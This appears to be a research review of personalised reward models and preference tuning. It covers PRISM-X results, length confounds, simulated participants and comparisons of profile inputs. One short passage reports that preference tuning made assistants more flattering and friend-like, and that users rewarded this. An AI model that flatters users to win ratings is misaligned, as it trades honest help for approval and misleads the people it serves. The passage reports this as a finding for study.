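A reward model that predicts choices better doesn't necessarily lead to better responses. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 generated responses, then compared each reward model's accuracy on three benchmarks with the quality of the responses it picked. A language model judged quality by the person's rubric. The rank correlation was 0.26 for their own benchmark and 0.09 for both the PRISM and Chatbot Arena parts of PersonalRewardBench. When they trained an assistant with each reward model instead, the correlations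 were 0.37 for their benchmark, 0.14 for PRISM and 0.03 for Chatbot Arena. They conclude that their benchmark better predicts response quality, but with six models a correlation has to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The judge also used the same rubrics as their benchmark, which gave that benchmark an advantage.

The more direct test is to ask people. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries in 2025. Each participant had four conversations, on different themes, with four assistants at once and without knowing which was which:

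- *Untuned:* Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as released.
- *Pooled tuning:* the same model after training on everyone's PRISM choices.
- *Personal tuning:* the same training, plus a vector for each participant, learned from that person's choices.
- *Profile prompting:* an untuned 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama model with text about the participant in its prompt.

Half of the profile prompts contained only demographics such as age, gender and employment. The other half also contained a profile that GPT-4o generated from the person's demographics, written wishes for an AI, past conversations and choices. The tuned models used direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The experiment therefore tests the kinds of personal information that reward models use, but not reward models themselves.

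| Assistant | First choice after one response | Change in rating after the conversation | Weekly price people would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 22.0% | – | – |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Profile prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

The changes in the last two columns are relative to the untuned assistant, and the ratings are on a 100-point scale. Pooled tuning produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personal vectors added a statistically significant 1.5 points, but the tuned assistants did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after the conversation. The experiment did not include an assistant with another participant's vector, so it can't show whether the extra 1.5 points depend on the individual.

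### Did the profiles fail or the short answers?

The average rating was 59 for prompts with a GPT-4o profile and 52 for prompts with demographics only. The untuned assistant also averaged about 59, judging by personal tuning's average of 65 and the differences in the table. Nearly all of the loss from profile prompting therefore seems to come from the demographic prompts, while the written profiles neither helped nor hurt, so the poor overall result doesn't show that written profiles are useless.

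Length explains much of the rest. The first responses averaged 262 characters with profile prompting, 306 for the untuned assistant and 355 for the tuned ones. An extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being picked by 1.57. At that rate, the 44-character gap between profile prompting and the untuned assistant would by itself multiply the odds by 0.82, close to the measured 0.80. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the penalty for profile prompting in choices and rankings was no longer significant. Pooled tuning also lost much of its advantage, while personal tuning kept a significant lead over the untuned assistant. A fair test of profiles would give the profile to a tuned assistant, or at least keep the lengths equal.

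Tuning also made the assistants more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rated responses with these traits higher even when length was equal. A user-conditioned reward model that predicts ratings perfectly would reward flattering responses for any user who likes flattery.

Two results are encouraging for developers who want to collect text. When participants reread the wishes for an AI that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the wishes still reflected their preferences. They also found personalisation more acceptable when it used preferences and ratings they had deliberately provided (an average of 74 out of 100) than when it inferred their preferences without asking (53).

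### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographics, self-description and written wishes for an AI, so the experiment also tests how well a language model predicts people's choices from their own general statements. GPT-4o ranked the assistants after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

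| Source of the ranking | Same first choice as the participant | Assistant pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, real conversations | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| Participant's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

The last column converts the reported rank correlations, assuming no ties. The bottom row compares participants' rankings with their own ratings from the same session, so it shows how consistent they were.

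The simulation accurately predicted how popular the assistants were overall, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between their popularity among simulated and real participants. But the version with its own conversations was hardly better at predicting individuals' choices than always guessing personal tuning, which was the first choice in 32% of cases after the opening response. A developer who tests only on simulated people could therefore choose the right system for the average user but learn little about whether it personalises correctly. The experiment doesn't show how much the participants' statements contributed, because it had no version without them.

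### Results by kind of text

The next table lists changes in pairwise accuracy on PRISM, each relative to the same study's model without personal information. The baselines differ too much across studies to rank the results.

| Text or answers about the person | Written by | Test | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe persona | Language model | 8B reward model, Ryan and colleagues | −1.2 |
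| P-GenRM description and criteria | Language model | 8B reward model, *P-GenRM* | +2.1 |
| PLUS profile | Language model | Known people, Nam and colleagues | +3.1 |
| PLUS profile | Language model | New people, Nam and colleagues | −3.2 |
| Survey priorities, as numbers | Participant | Known people, Nam and colleagues | +2.8 |
| Survey priorities, as numbers | Participant | New people, Nam and colleagues | −0.6 |
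| Written wishes for an AI | Participant | Prompted o3, *P-GenRM* | +1.8 |
| Self-description | Participant | Prompted o3, *P-GenRM* | +0.8 |
| Demographics | Participant, in a survey | Prompted o3, *P-GenRM* | +0.9 |

The three o3 results are the easiest to compare because they come from the same sample and are averages over five runs. Written wishes for an AI helped about twice as much as a self-description or demographics, plausibly because only the wishes are about AI. But o3 wasn't trained on people's choices, and a model trained on pooled choices might already predict much of what the wishes add.

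The most important missing row is open feedback. It is not a listed input for any of these systems, although every PRISM participant in their data had the opportunity to write some. The nearest result is the 0.13-point gain in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which came from a linear model and search rules that missed most requests about length. To isolate the effect of comments, a study should compare two identical reward models, one given a person's earlier choices and comments and the other given only the choices. A third version should receive the same choices with someone else's comments on the same subject, since additional text about a subject may improve prediction regardless of who wrote it.

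Several smaller comparisons are also missing. Neither PLUS nor SynthesizeMe has a swap test on PRISM with a reward model trained to use its profiles. P-GenRM was not compared with a pooled model that also writes criteria. None of these systems was tested on Community Alignment's explanations of individual choices.

The size of the data limits how small a gain such tests can detect. Under the protocol's assumptions, a test on PRISM could reliably detect a gain of about 1.5 points from open feedback if all 1,396 participants took a turn in the test set. A test on Community Alignment, with 3,603 annotators, could detect a gain of about 1 point.
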